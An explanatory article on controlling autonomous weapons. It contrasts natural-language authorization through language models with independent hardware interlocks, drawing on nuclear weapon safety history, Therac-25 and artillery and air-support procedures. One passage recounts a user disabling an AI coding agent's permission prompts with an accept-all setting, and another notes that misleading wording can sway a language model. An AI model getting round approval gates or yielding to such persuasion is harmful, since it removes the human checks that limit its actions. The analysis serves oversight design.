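# Natural-language authorization and hard interlocks in the control of autonomous weapons

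## What are conversational approval and a hard interlock?

Conversational approval, also called natural-language authorization, is permission to use force that a person gives in ordinary speech or text to a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text. The model interprets the permission and passes it on as machine commands. A hard interlock is a physical or cryptographic device, separate from the software that plans the attack, that keeps the weapon from arming or firing until a person releases it. Both involve a person in the use of force, but conversational approval only sets what the system is permitted to do and doesn't limit what the weapon can do.

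Commanders have always given orders in words, but until recently the listener was another person. Early in 2026, the Pentagon opened a $100 million prize challenge for voice-controlled drone swarms, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*. Plain speech is fast, and every officer already knows how to use it. It is harder to say whether commanding weapons this way preserves meaningful human control, a standard that governments and campaigners have debated since 2013. Under this standard, people must have enough understanding of and influence over each use of force to be responsible for it.

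### From finding a target to firing

An attack is a chain of steps, and a person can make a decision at any of them. American airmen describe the chain with six verbs: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The phrase grew out of a 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force Chief of Staff, who predicted that his service would be able to find, track and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. "Engage" and "assess" came later, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) recounts.

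Some of these verbs cover several acts. In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, the "target" step alone includes checking the no-strike list, estimating harm to civilians, choosing a weapon and getting approval. Dividing the steps more finely makes it easier to see where in the process a person is involved.

| Step | What happens | Where a person can decide |
|---|---|---|
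| Find | Sensors detect something that may be a target | A commander chooses where to look, and for what |
| Identify | Analysts or software establish what it is and exactly where it is | An analyst confirms or rejects the identification |
| Nominate | A person or a program proposes it as a target | An officer puts it forward or drops it |
| Approve | Someone with the authority to engage permits an attack | That officer weighs the law, the rules of engagement and the risk to civilians |
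| Assign a weapon | Staff or software match a drone, missile or gun to the target | A staff officer picks the weapon, and with it the size of the blast |
| Arm | The weapon's safety devices release | An operator throws a switch or sends a code |
| Fire | The weapon shoots, launches or makes its final dive | A pilot or gunner acts, or holds back |
| Assess | Sensors examine the result | A commander decides whether to strike again |

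Conversational approval belongs at the "approve" step, though a model that also writes the commands will usually assign the weapon too. An interlock comes later, at "arm" or "fire". The order of the steps can vary. A drone may already be circling when an officer approves its target, and steps are expected to overlap under the doctrine.

The time available varies even more. For planned targets, Air Force staffs begin work 72 to 96 hours ahead. For targets that appear without warning, which the doctrine handles by "dynamic targeting", the whole chain may have to run in minutes. Much of the military interest in plain-language command comes from this time pressure. If a commander can say what she wants once and have software turn it into tasks for twenty drones, she saves the time her staff would otherwise spend typing.

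### Permission and possibility

Having permission to fire a weapon is different from being able to fire it. Permission depends on whether an officer with the authority to order a strike has done so, while ability depends on the weapon's mechanics, wiring or code. A soldier without orders can fire a loaded rifle, and a missile crew with valid orders cannot launch a missile that is still locked. The best-known lock of this kind is the permissive action link, which stops anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon until they enter the right code.

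An approval prompt is not a hard interlock if the software that displays it can be set to skip it. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview from his ChinaTalk podcast, Schneider describes working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which kept prompting him for permission before it acted. After pressing the key for "yes" again and again, he looked up how to stop the prompts, found a setting that accepts everything, and has used it since. The stakes were low and he was happy with the result, but one setting could remove the gate because it was part of the software it was meant to restrain. With a hard interlock, the weapon stays inert until a separate device releases it, whatever the planning software does and whoever reconfigures that software.

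The drawback of a hard interlock is that somebody has to operate it, and if the release signal travels by radio, an enemy can disarm the weapon by jamming the signal. Michael Horowitz, the University of Pennsylvania professor whom Schneider interviews, oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote US policy on autonomous weapons. He says Ukrainian pilots lose drones to jamming so often that some weapons now finish the last kilometre on their own. An interlock that needed a fresh signal in that last kilometre would make those weapons vulnerable to jamming again. One that an operator releases before launch would avoid this problem, but nobody could hold the weapon back afterwards.

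### What a language model does with an order

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given all the tokens so far. After "stay clear of the", "village" might get a high probability, "town" a lower one, and thousands of others almost none. The system picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so the same request can produce different answers. Engineers can set the system to always pick the most likely token, which removes most of the variation, but the resulting text can still be wrong, and a small change in the wording of an order can change it. With older fire-control software, an engineer can trace an action to a rule that a programmer wrote, but nobody can yet reliably trace a large language model's output to what produced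 it.

On its own, a language model produces only text. To act, it sends tool calls, which are structured instructions to other programs. A tool call names an operation and fills in fields for the task, the place, the kind of object, and the start and end times. The receiving program carries it out, for example by sending a drone to a patch of sky. A language model that can act in this way is called an agent. The receiving program can reject a call with an empty field or an impossible coordinate. These checks don't catch a call that names the wrong bank of the river, because that call is well formed.

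Conversational approval can happen in the software that assigns a weapon its tasks, even if the weapon itself carries no language model. Transformer describes drones of the kind flying in Ukraine, which often carry a small image-recognition program for split-second judgments while distant data centers do the heavier computing. Horowitz said in early 2026 that the Pentagon was not building language models into autonomous weapons, and that the models were not ready for it.

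### How much the weapon does alone

An approval has to settle different things in advance depending on how much the weapon does on its own afterwards. The usual American terms for these degrees of autonomy come from Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) matches the directive's categories to the more familiar terms of a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop.

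A semi-autonomous weapon system, once active, is meant to engage only targets that an operator has already selected, so a human is in the loop. The operator may also select a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of tanks, but not a general class of target, such as a model of tank. With the Bumblebee, an AI-powered drone in use in Ukraine, a person picks the target and the drone can carry out the rest of the attack by itself, including the final strike.

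An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ..." Some are operator-supervised, meaning that a person "on the loop" watches and can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The standard example is Phalanx, the rapid-firing gun that defends warships against missiles, so long as a sailor is watching and can stop it. The U.S. Navy says that Phalanx searches for, tracks and engages targets, and checks for a kill, on its own. Horowitz explains that a crew switches the algorithm on when it faces more incoming missiles than it can handle.

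With the human out of the loop, nobody can intervene. On July 6, 2026, a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians at a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, relays that these were probably the first deaths Russia has inflicted with no human in the loop. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of reporting by The New York Times, Ukrainian investigators found from the wreckage that the drones in the attack had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and that they carried a small Nvidia computer with stored images of the terrain. The investigators believe that an operator sends such a drone toward a place, such as a gas station, where it picks out an object it has learned to recognize, such as a propane tank. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time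 for New Rules*, argues that the operators chose a category of target but not a specific victim. Under the directive's wording, choosing a category is not enough, so the drone would be autonomous. One could reply that the operators chose the gas station and left only the aim point to the machine, which would make the case closer to borderline.

The same weapon can fall on either side of that line, depending on how its owners use it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril that can reportedly run a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still makes the final decision to engage. The definitions may also change, since the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026)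 announced a memorandum that orders an updated directive. Gallego (2026), a senator's letter to the Pentagon, dates that order to June 5.

### One order, three systems

Suppose a commander gives this order at midnight: "Strike the launchers north of the river if they move before dawn, and stay clear of the village."

A human subordinate would find nothing odd in the commander's sentence. It grants permission in advance for an event that may never happen, and it sets the scope of the approval, which covers targets (launchers), area (north of the river and away from the village), period (until dawn) and weapons (left open). Her sentence could mean three launchers that she has just seen on a screen, in which case a drone that attacks only those three is semi-autonomous, or it could mean any launcher that turns up, in which case the drone has to select the targets and is autonomous. Just Security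 describes a case in between, in which a swarm sets out to attack a particular tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time it arrives. The directive does not make clear whether the swarm may then hunt them one by one.

With conversational approval only, the language model reads the order and writes tool calls that station drones over the launchers, with the conditions attached. When a launcher moves at three in the morning, a drone attacks it without anyone having to act after midnight. If the model has put the village's boundary in the wrong place, the resulting attack also goes ahead without further human action.

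When the system has only an interlock and no language model, a staff officer hears the order, plots the river and the village, and enters the drones' tasks by hand. The drones fly with their warheads locked. When a launcher moves, the officer holding the release sends a code that allows a drone to arm. The lock contains no information about villages, but the officer can look at the picture one last time before sending the code. If he is slow, or the link is down, the launcher gets away.

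With both conversational approval and a hard interlock, the model writes the tasks and the drones take up their positions, but the warheads stay locked until the officer releases them. This gives the officer a chance to catch a misplaced boundary before a strike. The officer is more likely to notice the error on a map that shows the drone's actual target and the village beside it than from a "ready" light.

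### Three questions about any approval

An approval raises three separate questions: whether an authorized person gave it, whether the machine interpreted it correctly, and whether it was sound. A system can do well on one of these and fail on another.

Under Air Force doctrine, the authority to engage depends on the target. The crews flying a planned mission normally hold it. For a target that appears suddenly, authority should go to whichever command post has the best information and a direct line to the weapon's operators, and for certain sensitive targets it may rest with someone above the joint force commander. A system that takes orders must therefore verify both who is giving the order and whether that person may approve this target now. A coded interlock gives good evidence that someone with the code released the weapon, but a voice or typed message gives much weaker evidence of who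 gave the order unless something else proves who sent it.

Even a genuine order from the right officer can be misunderstood. The same doctrine requires that the weapon's operator receive and understand an engagement order. People usually check understanding with a read-back, in which the listener repeats the order to the person who gave it. A language model can also produce a fluent read-back, but the drones act on its tool calls, so somebody has to compare those calls with the order. A lock that checks only a code will open even if the model has misread the order.

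Soundness is about whether the person should have approved at all, and people can be hurt by an unsound approval even when the approval mechanism works perfectly. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon through a 27-hour firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorized them to fire, and they hit the wrong position, wounding two Rangers. Ramos had the authority, and he does not blame his men for misunderstanding him. A read-back would have repeated the mistake, and he would have turned a key if the guns had needed one. He thinks that software able to compare the sensor feeds and flag contradictions might have changed the outcome, though he would still leave the decision to fire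 in close ground combat to a person.

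## How do weapons interlocks work, and what have they prevented?

Engineers have built interlocks against accidents, theft, disloyal crew members and false orders, and a device that stops one of these may do nothing about the others.

Most public knowledge of the subject comes from nuclear weapons, because the US government has declassified part of their history.

### The last switch at Goldsboro

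The interlock in the first American atomic bombs was the separation of the capsule of nuclear material from the rest of the bomb. Crews inserted the capsule at the last moment, sometimes in an aircraft already on its way to the target. Plummer and Greenwood (1998), in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, call this the ultimate in detonation safety, because the weapon was incomplete until then. For this reason, the bomb on a bomber that crashed near Albuquerque in 1950 could not have produced a nuclear explosion.

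Fear of a surprise attack ended the practice of keeping a bomb's nuclear material separate, because assembly took too long. Designers sealed the material inside the bomb, and Strategic Air Command, which flew the nuclear bombers, kept some of the planes loaded and ready. Preventing an accidental detonation then depended on switches. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental nuclear detonation a "negligible factor", according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014).

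On January 24, 1961, a B-52 on airborne alert broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each fell out. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) reprints a passage on the accident from a later review by Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons. One bomb had a safety pin that the crew could pull from the cockpit with a cord, but the twisting of the aircraft pulled it out. When the bomb dropped clear, its generator started. As it fell, pressure switches closed, the parachute opened, a timer ran and the batteries activated. On landing, a crush switch sent the signal to fire. The bomb did not detonate only because the ready-safe switch, which a crew member had to operate from the cockpit, was still set to "safe".

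The cords were themselves a safety measure. Two years earlier General Thomas Power, head of Strategic Air Command, had proposed scrapping them for operational reasons, and their removal was already under way when the bomber crashed.

In 1969, Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, reviewed the accident. According to the Lincoln Daily News (2013), he counted four safety mechanisms. One had no effect in the air, and the aircraft's break-up defeated two more. The fourth was what he called a "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch". He concluded that the bomb was not safe enough to fly on airborne alert. In a film Sandia made for its staff, an engineer says that switches of this kind had operated inadvertently in about thirty other incidents.

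One can reply that the switch worked, and another remark in the film concedes that some people would say the bomb did exactly what its designers intended. The second bomb makes that reply less comforting. Its switch had also been on "safe", but the impact turned the indicator to "armed". It did not produce a nuclear explosion because its parachute had never opened, so the timer did not start the high-voltage battery, and because the same impact had broken the switch's contacts. (Accounts differ on whether its conventional explosive went off. The Sandia review records a detonation, while Plummer and Greenwood write that there was no explosion.)

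Counting the safety mechanisms overstates the protection they offered. Suppose that three barriers each fail in one accident out of a hundred. All three fail together in one accident out of a million if the failures are unrelated, but perhaps in as many as one out of a hundred if a single event can defeat all three. Several of the Mark 39's barriers responded to conditions that occur when a crew drops a bomb on purpose, and nearly all of those conditions also occur when a bomber breaks up in the air.

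### Strong links, weak links and the exclusion region

Before Goldsboro, engineers had often counted on the accident to disable the bomb. They assumed that solder would melt in a fire and break the circuit, or that a short to ground would kill the electrical system, and they built elaborate probability models on these assumptions. Plummer and Greenwood call this a fatal flaw, because some of the assumptions had no technical basis. Charred insulation, for example, can carry current to unexpected places. In the 1970s Sandia staff took a board of burned and crushed weapon parts to briefings to make this point. According to the National Security Archive (2022), the display infuriated some defense officials, who saw it as an attack on how they managed the stockpile.

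In the newer design, a barrier surrounds the parts needed for detonation, enclosing a space called the exclusion region or exclusion zone. The barrier keeps out electrical energy from any source, including lightning and the aircraft's own wiring. A barrier with no opening would prevent intended detonations as well as accidental ones, so the design needs one gate.

That gate is the strong link, a rugged mechanical switch that lets energy through only after receiving one particular pattern of pulses. The pattern often has 24 pulses of two kinds, which allows 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, combinations. Most strong links allow a single try, and one wrong pulse locks the mechanism. Damaged wiring doesn't produce truly random signals, so engineers also choose patterns unlike anything a fault is likely to generate.

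No barrier survives every fire, so the weapon also has a weak link, a part that it needs in order to detonate and that fails early. One example is a capacitor made of materials with a low melting point. In burning jet fuel, the capacitor melts before the strong link or the barrier fails, and the weapon can then no longer detonate.

Modern American warheads carry two strong links in each firing set, as the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* explains. One opens on a signal of human intent, which a person must enter and the weapon may not store. The other opens when sensors detect the right trajectory. The crash at Goldsboro imitated the trajectory well enough, but it could not have produced a 24-step intent signal. The probability of a premature nuclear detonation must be no greater than one in a billion over a weapon's life in normal conditions, and one in a million for each accident.

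These measures guard against accidents but do little against a thief. The pattern isn't even secret, according to *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004), a set of slides by a computer security researcher. Bellovin also reports a conclusion from the safety literature that keyboards are unsuitable for entering the pattern. Rules of this sort address the worry that a machine between the person and the lock might store the whole pattern and send it after a single keystroke or fault. The pattern would then no longer be evidence that someone had acted deliberately.

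Sandia designed the first strong links in the 1960s, and workers were still assembling them by hand half a century later, sometimes with tweezers under a microscope (Sandia Lab News, 2013). The devices have stayed mechanical because engineers can predict how such mechanisms will behave.

### Codes against unauthorized use

Permissive action links are locks meant to stop people from using nuclear weapons without authorization. By the early 1960s, the United States had spread nuclear weapons across Europe, some with allied forces, while American law reserved the decision to use them to the president. Bellovin says the original worry was America's allies, but also lists enemy countries, terrorists, and rogue or pressured American troops among those the locks were supposed to stop.

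The armed forces resisted interlocks because officers resented the suggestion that they could not be trusted and feared that a lock might jam when they needed the weapon. A National Security Archive posting that OpEdNews reprinted describes a paper in which the Joint Chiefs found nothing wrong with existing custody and control. It also records two doubts about early interlock proposals that still hold: a lock does not stop anyone from seizing a weapon or keep commanders in the field from using one too soon.

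President Kennedy overruled the resistance on June 6, 1962. His order, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands. A memo from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, came with it and separated four purposes in order of difficulty:

- stopping a single psychotic individual
- meeting the legal and political requirements of American control
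- preventing unauthorized use by American or allied troops in a crisis or in combat
- making a weapon useless to an organized group or foreign power that seized it

Wiesner thought that existing measures already met the first goal in part. The last could not be met until engineers could make a weapon destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock. For anything in between, he expected the available hardware to be adequate. Bombs and longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number. Some bombs would get a plain combination lock over the socket for the arming plug. The full programme would cost an estimated $23.4 million, with installation complete by August 1964.

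He also pointed out in his memo that a headquarters at any level could hold the combination. If necessary, the government could give it to the American custodian in the field. The lock would still be in place but would no longer keep the custodian from arming the weapon, so readiness and control would be exactly as they were before the locks were installed.

According to Bellovin, the generals came to accept the locks once they saw that locked weapons could be placed closer to the front, since Soviet troops who overran the position would not capture a usable bomb. Installation was slower than Kennedy's order suggested. Some weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no lock in 1974, and in 1981 half the locks in service were mechanical combination locks.

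### Were the Minuteman codes all zeros?

Kennedy's order did not cover Minuteman, the intercontinental missile in silos across the American plains. According to a summary of the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), officials in August 1963 were still putting off a decision until they had a feasibility study. The missiles later got a coded device, but there is a dispute about what code the Air Force put into it.

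Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s and later a scholar of nuclear command, wrote in a 2004 column that Strategic Air Command had set the codes to eight zeros because it feared that the real ones might not reach the crews in wartime. He recalled that crews following the launch checklist had to make sure the dials showed only zeros. According to Blair, this lasted until 1977, and Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense when the locks went in, was shocked to hear of it decades later.

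The Air Force denied Blair's claim that the codes were set to zeros. In 2014 *Foreign Policy* reported its statement to the House Armed Services Committee that a code of eight zeros had "never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile. Read narrowly, the statement doesn't contradict Blair, since nobody has ever enabled one of these missiles for war. If the Air Force meant that the codes were never set to zeros, then either it or Blair is wrong. There is little public evidence beyond Blair's memory of a checklist he used as an officer and an official denial with few details. Bellovin's slides also give the code as eight zeros but cite no document. Blair's account is plausible because it is specific and he was in a position to know, but it remains unproven.

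If Blair was right, an inspector could have found every device in perfect working order and still missed that everyone with access knew the code. Wiesner had described a deliberate version of this problem. A coded lock prevents unauthorized use only while its code is secret, and the people who keep the code may have strong reasons to make it easy to find.

### Two people and two crews

Even with a code of zeros, no single officer could have launched a Minuteman missile. The two-person rule exists to stop one disloyal or unstable person. It requires at least two qualified people to be present wherever someone has access to a nuclear weapon, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong.

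The missile launch procedure physically enforces the two-person rule. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes the procedure at Delta One, a former launch control centre in South Dakota. When an alarm sounds and a coded message comes over the speaker, the two officers check that the message is authentic, unlock a red safe and take out a key each. One reads out the code letters and the other verifies and repeats them. They then turn their keys together, at switches placed twelve feet apart so that one person cannot turn both. The missile still does not launch until a second "vote" arrives from another control centre or an airborne command post.

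Protection against a forged order depends on the codes that officers check beforehand, because two loyal officers who believe a false order will both turn their keys. *The myth of the big red button*, Wiese's Air Force article about the current missiles, adds that crews need a code to enable a missile before they can launch it.

Titan II silos also had keys too far apart for one person to turn together. The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* notes that the two-man rule relies on this kind of layout as well as on regulations. On bombers, Strategic Air Command added a second switch, away from the arming controls, so that another crew member had to confirm the intent to release a bomb. The Soviet Union relied more on people. Bellovin says it turned down an American offer of lock technology in 1971, preferring to have the military, the KGB and a political officer watch one another.

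### Always and never

People who work on nuclear weapons talk about the "always/never rule". A weapon must always work when the president orders its use and must never detonate otherwise. These demands conflict because every lock that can stop an unauthorized launch can also stop an authorized one.

A 1959 Sandia study called safety "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages", because absolute safety would leave the country without useful weapons. General Power wrote the same month of a "point of balance" between safety and quick reaction. The Navy long insisted on a removable part that the local commander would keep until the decision to fire, but could not accept this for submarine missiles because it reduced readiness too much. Strategic Command now quantifies part of the "always" requirement, that weapons must always work when ordered. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis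 of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026), it estimates the probability that crews will receive a valid order and do everything needed to commit the weapon.

The trade-off isn't fixed, however. In the Minuteman system, one crew cannot launch alone, and other crews can override a crew that tries to block a valid order. Some invented numbers show why this helps. Suppose that five crews can vote, and that each has a one in ten chance of being out of action when a real order comes and a one in ten thousand chance of going rogue.

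| Rule | A valid launch fails | Rogue crews can launch |
|---|---|---|
| One designated crew decides | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Any one of five crews is enough | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 2,000 |
| Any two of five crews are needed | about 1 in 2,200 | about 1 in 10 million |

Requiring two votes out of five makes a wrongful launch less likely and a valid launch more likely than relying on a single crew. It takes four more crews, and a valid launch is still less certain than if any one of the five could act alone. Both advantages over a single crew also depend on the crews failing independently. A convincing false order that reached all of them would make them fail together, much as one crash defeated several barriers at Goldsboro.

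### Interlocks on conventional weapons

Ordinary munitions also have interlocks, and most are cheap enough to put on every shell. A fuze is the device that sets off a munition's explosive. The US military standard for fuze safety, MIL-STD-1316, requires at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent arming by itself. A different physical condition must release each feature, and at least one of those conditions must occur only after launch begins. In an artillery shell, the shock of firing commonly releases one feature and the shell's spin in flight releases the other. The fuze also delays arming until the shell is a safe distance from the gun. The standard allows a failure rate of no more than about one in a million before anyone deliberately starts the arming sequence.

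These features protect the people who store, carry and fire the shell. If a crate falls off a truck, the shell inside undergoes a shock but does not spin, so it does not arm. The features do not prevent a wrongful launch, because a shell fired at the wrong village accelerates and spins just as it would if fired at the intended target.

A combat pilot has a master arm switch, which connects or cuts the circuits that release bombs and fire missiles. While it is off, pressing the trigger does nothing, so the switch guards against accidental presses. The same pilot controls both the switch and the trigger, so no second person has to agree before a weapon is fired.

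The closest existing model for an autonomous weapon may be on Aegis warships, whose combat system can track and attack incoming aircraft and missiles. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, describes it in *Army of None* (2018). The crew chooses how much the system does alone. In the most automatic mode, it fires at anything that meets criteria the captain has approved in advance, unless someone intervenes. A separate hardware control, the Fire Inhibit Switch, keeps the ship's weapons from firing until a sailor turns its key, whatever the software commands.

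The captain can therefore let software run the fastest part of the fight and still have a way to stop it that does not depend on the software. The switch can limit the harm from a programming error or badly written criteria if someone notices in time. It does not help when the crew is mistaken, as when the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 with its captain's approval.

### When software replaced the hardware

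Some of the clearest evidence on what a hardware interlock adds to software comes from the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. It gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and some of them died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

The Therac-25 could treat patients with a beam of electrons or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a far stronger electron beam at a metal target, and a turntable moved the right equipment into the path for each mode. The strong beam could kill a patient if the target was not in place. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. The company left much of that hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on the computer to make the same checks.

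At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, an operator typed the letter for X-rays by mistake and changed it to the letter for electrons. She finished the correction during the roughly eight seconds the machine took to set its magnets, and the software did not register the change. The screen showed the correct settings while the machine was in a dangerous mixture of the two modes. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54". Operators saw such messages often and had learned to continue past them, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the patient received a second dose. A different error caused the overdose in Yakima, Washington, the following January. A counter that could only go up to 255 rolled over to zero, and at zero the program skipped its check on the turntable's position.

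The Therac-20 contained the same kind of software error as the Therac-25 in Tyler. Its users were puzzled by blown fuses, but nobody received an overdose because the hardware shut the beam off. The two machines ran similar software, so the separate interlock seems to have prevented deaths on the Therac-20.

Leveson and Turner warn against blaming the Therac-25 accidents on just one or two software bugs. The company's safety analysis excluded residual software errors, and its managers were slow to believe the hospitals' reports. Hardware can fail too, but the company's eventual corrections included independent hardware protection. A radiotherapy machine is in one respect an easy case for interlocks, because its designers could list the dangerous states in advance.

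### What makes an interlock hard

A hard interlock must be independent of the system it checks. The Therac-25's software checks failed partly because they ran in the same program, on the same computer, as the functions they were checking. Even a separate box is not independent if it relies on the same sensors, memory or commands. The Army had a similar problem with the Pershing II missile in the 1980s. During training exercises, a computer ran the launch countdown and stopped one second before take-off. William Stevens, a Sandia safety official, thought this risked a deliberate unauthorized launch, and the eventual remedy was a device on the missile's first stage that needed its own coded signal. An interlock must also sit on a path that every launch has to take, and Bellovin advises computer engineers to find that path and block it.

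The second property is that the weapon does not fire by default. A strong link stays locked without the right pattern, a Minuteman missile stays in its silo without a second launch vote, and a melted capacitor disables the warhead. This is plainly the right default for a nuclear weapon in peacetime. For some conventional weapons, the right default depends on which mistake is worse, because a ship under missile attack may sink if its defences stay locked.

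Engineers must also be able to test the lock. According to the National Security Archive, reviewers of the American stockpile in the mid-1970s could not predict when certain accidents would cause a nuclear detonation, or even show how unsafe a given weapon was. Strong links made safety easier to assess because it came to depend on a few parts that engineers could burn, crush and shock without foreseeing every accident. Sandia also had a separately funded group assess each design. Outside reviewers can find serious flaws. A safety review of the Polaris A-3 submarine missile found that a knowledgeable crew member could tamper with its circuits and launch it, and the Navy had to spend millions of dollars on changes. Testing and review of this kind suit a lock with one right code and a few moving parts, but a language model accepts any sentence in any wording, so testers can only sample what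 it might do.

Persuasion has no effect on a hard interlock. The lock checks whether the code is correct, and no appeal to urgency, rank or changed circumstances alters the result. A language model has to respond to wording and context to be useful for taking orders, so a misleading message can change what it does. The people who hold the code can still be persuaded. If the planning software shows an officer a convincing but false picture of the situation, he may release the lock even though it is working perfectly.

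## How do soldiers already authorize strikes by voice?

Most battlefield weapons have no coded lock. A howitzer's crew can fire it without a code, and whether they do usually depends on a conversation over the radio. Armies have spent more than a century reducing errors in these exchanges. In June 1898, US Marines attacked a Spanish camp at Cuzco Well in Cuba while a warship fired in support. Gunners then had to see what they were shooting at, because nobody had a good way to direct them from a distance. The U.S. Marine Corps' *MCRP 3-10F.2*, a handbook on supporting fire, notes that the ship's fire could be as hazardous to the Marines as to the enemy. During the battle, a sergeant stood in the open to signal the ship with a flag.

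Radio removed the need to see the target, but a listener who can't see it has to picture it from someone else's words. The procedures for these radio exchanges therefore restrict what the speaker and listener may say, and in what order.

### An artillery call for fire

The observer who can see a target is usually miles from the guns. An older U.S. Marine Corps manual calls the observer the "eyes" of the system and the fire direction center its "brain". The center turns the observer's report into settings for the guns.

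The observer's request is a call for fire. The observer sends its six elements in a fixed order over three transmissions, according to Honest MOS's *Call for Fire*, which draws on the Army's published manuals.

| Transmission | What the observer gives |
|---|---|
| First | A call sign, then a warning order: the kind of mission and the method of locating the target |
| Second | The target's location, as a map grid, a direction and distance, or a shift from a known point |
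| Third | A description of the target, how to engage it (including a warning if friendly troops are close), and who decides the moment of firing |

The center reads back each transmission, and the observer corrects any mistake before going on. One wrong digit in a grid reference can shift where the shells land by a kilometre or more. Ships follow the same pattern with two transmissions instead of three, according to *Elements of the Call For Fire*.

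If an enemy could be on the radio, the center also has to check who is calling. It issues a challenge, and the observer looks up the reply in a code table they both have. Army manuals have described a reply that takes more than twenty seconds as suspect, since an impostor might be stalling.

The center then tells the observer what it is about to fire. In the usual kind of mission, the guns first fire a round or two, and the observer sends corrections based on where they land before the full fire begins. The observer and the center's staff have usually learned the same procedure. The Marine Corps Training Command expects students to get effective fire onto a target within three adjustments and to describe the center's message from memory without error.

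### Clearing an aircraft to attack

Close air support is an attack from the air on enemies near friendly troops. It needs a stricter procedure because there is usually no trial round before the bomb. A joint terminal attack controller, who is specially qualified for the job, directs the attack from the ground. The American rules are in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-09.3*, revised in 2014 and 2019.

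The controller briefs the pilot in nine lines. The first three cover the approach to the target, and the controller may shorten them in some circumstances. The other six give the target's elevation, description and location, how the controller will mark it, where the nearest friendly troops are and which way the pilot should leave. The controller then gives restrictions, such as a direction from which the pilot must attack. The pilot must read back at least the elevation, the location and the restrictions.

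A correct read-back still doesn't permit an attack. The two must first agree that they are talking about the same spot on the ground, and to do so they use words with one meaning each. "Tally" means that the pilot sees the target, while "visual" means that the pilot sees friendly forces. Some of these words have different meanings in everyday English. *Multiservice tactical brevity code*, Azizi Search's copy of the standard vocabulary, defines "bingo" as the fuel a pilot needs to get home. Artillery observers who miss a message say "say again", because "repeat" is an order to fire the same mission a second time.

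At the start, the controller announces the type of control, which determines what the controller must see and whether one clearance can cover several attacks. Type 1 requires the controller to see both the aircraft and the target. Marine Corps Training Command gives language barriers with allied aircrew as one reason to choose it. Type 2 doesn't require the controller to see both, but each attack still needs its own clearance. In Type 3, a single clearance can cover several attacks within limits the controller sets.

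For the first two types, the pilot calls "in" when turning toward the target and the controller replies "cleared hot", according to Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site. "Cleared hot" gives the pilot permission to release a weapon, but the trigger works whether or not the controller has said it.

### Kunduz, 2015

On October 3, 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a trauma hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) in the Afghan city of Kunduz. The Taliban had taken the city, and a small US special forces team was helping Afghan troops win it back. They meant to hit a compound of the Afghan intelligence service, about 400 metres from the hospital, that they believed the Taliban held.

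According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Lessons Learned Vignette*, the gunship's crew took off an hour early, expecting to receive the rest of their mission data in flight, but the aircraft's satellite link failed. The controller's video receiver wasn't working either. He passed the correct coordinates, but the crew had moved several miles out to avoid a missile. From there, the aircraft's sensors pointed at an open field, and the crew asked what the target looked like.

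The answer passed through several people. Cox (2020), a former Army lawyer who has studied the strike at length, reconstructs the chain from the evidence in *Answers to MSF's Questions in Response to the U.S. Military Investigation*. An Afghan soldier got the description by telephone and gave it through an interpreter to the American ground commander, whose controller relayed it to the aircraft. The commander remembered the description as a long T-shaped building in a walled compound with an arched gate. The hospital matched it, but the Defense Department judged that many other buildings in Kunduz would too.

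The crew had a chance to correct the mistake. Air Force Times' *Pilots, crew of AC-130 gunship acknowledged confusion before striking Kunduz hospital* (2016) prints parts of the cockpit transcript. When the sensor operator tried the coordinates again, his sensor pointed at a different compound, which was the right one, and he told the crew. The navigator did not pass this on but asked for another description, and the crew decided that the hospital fitted it better.

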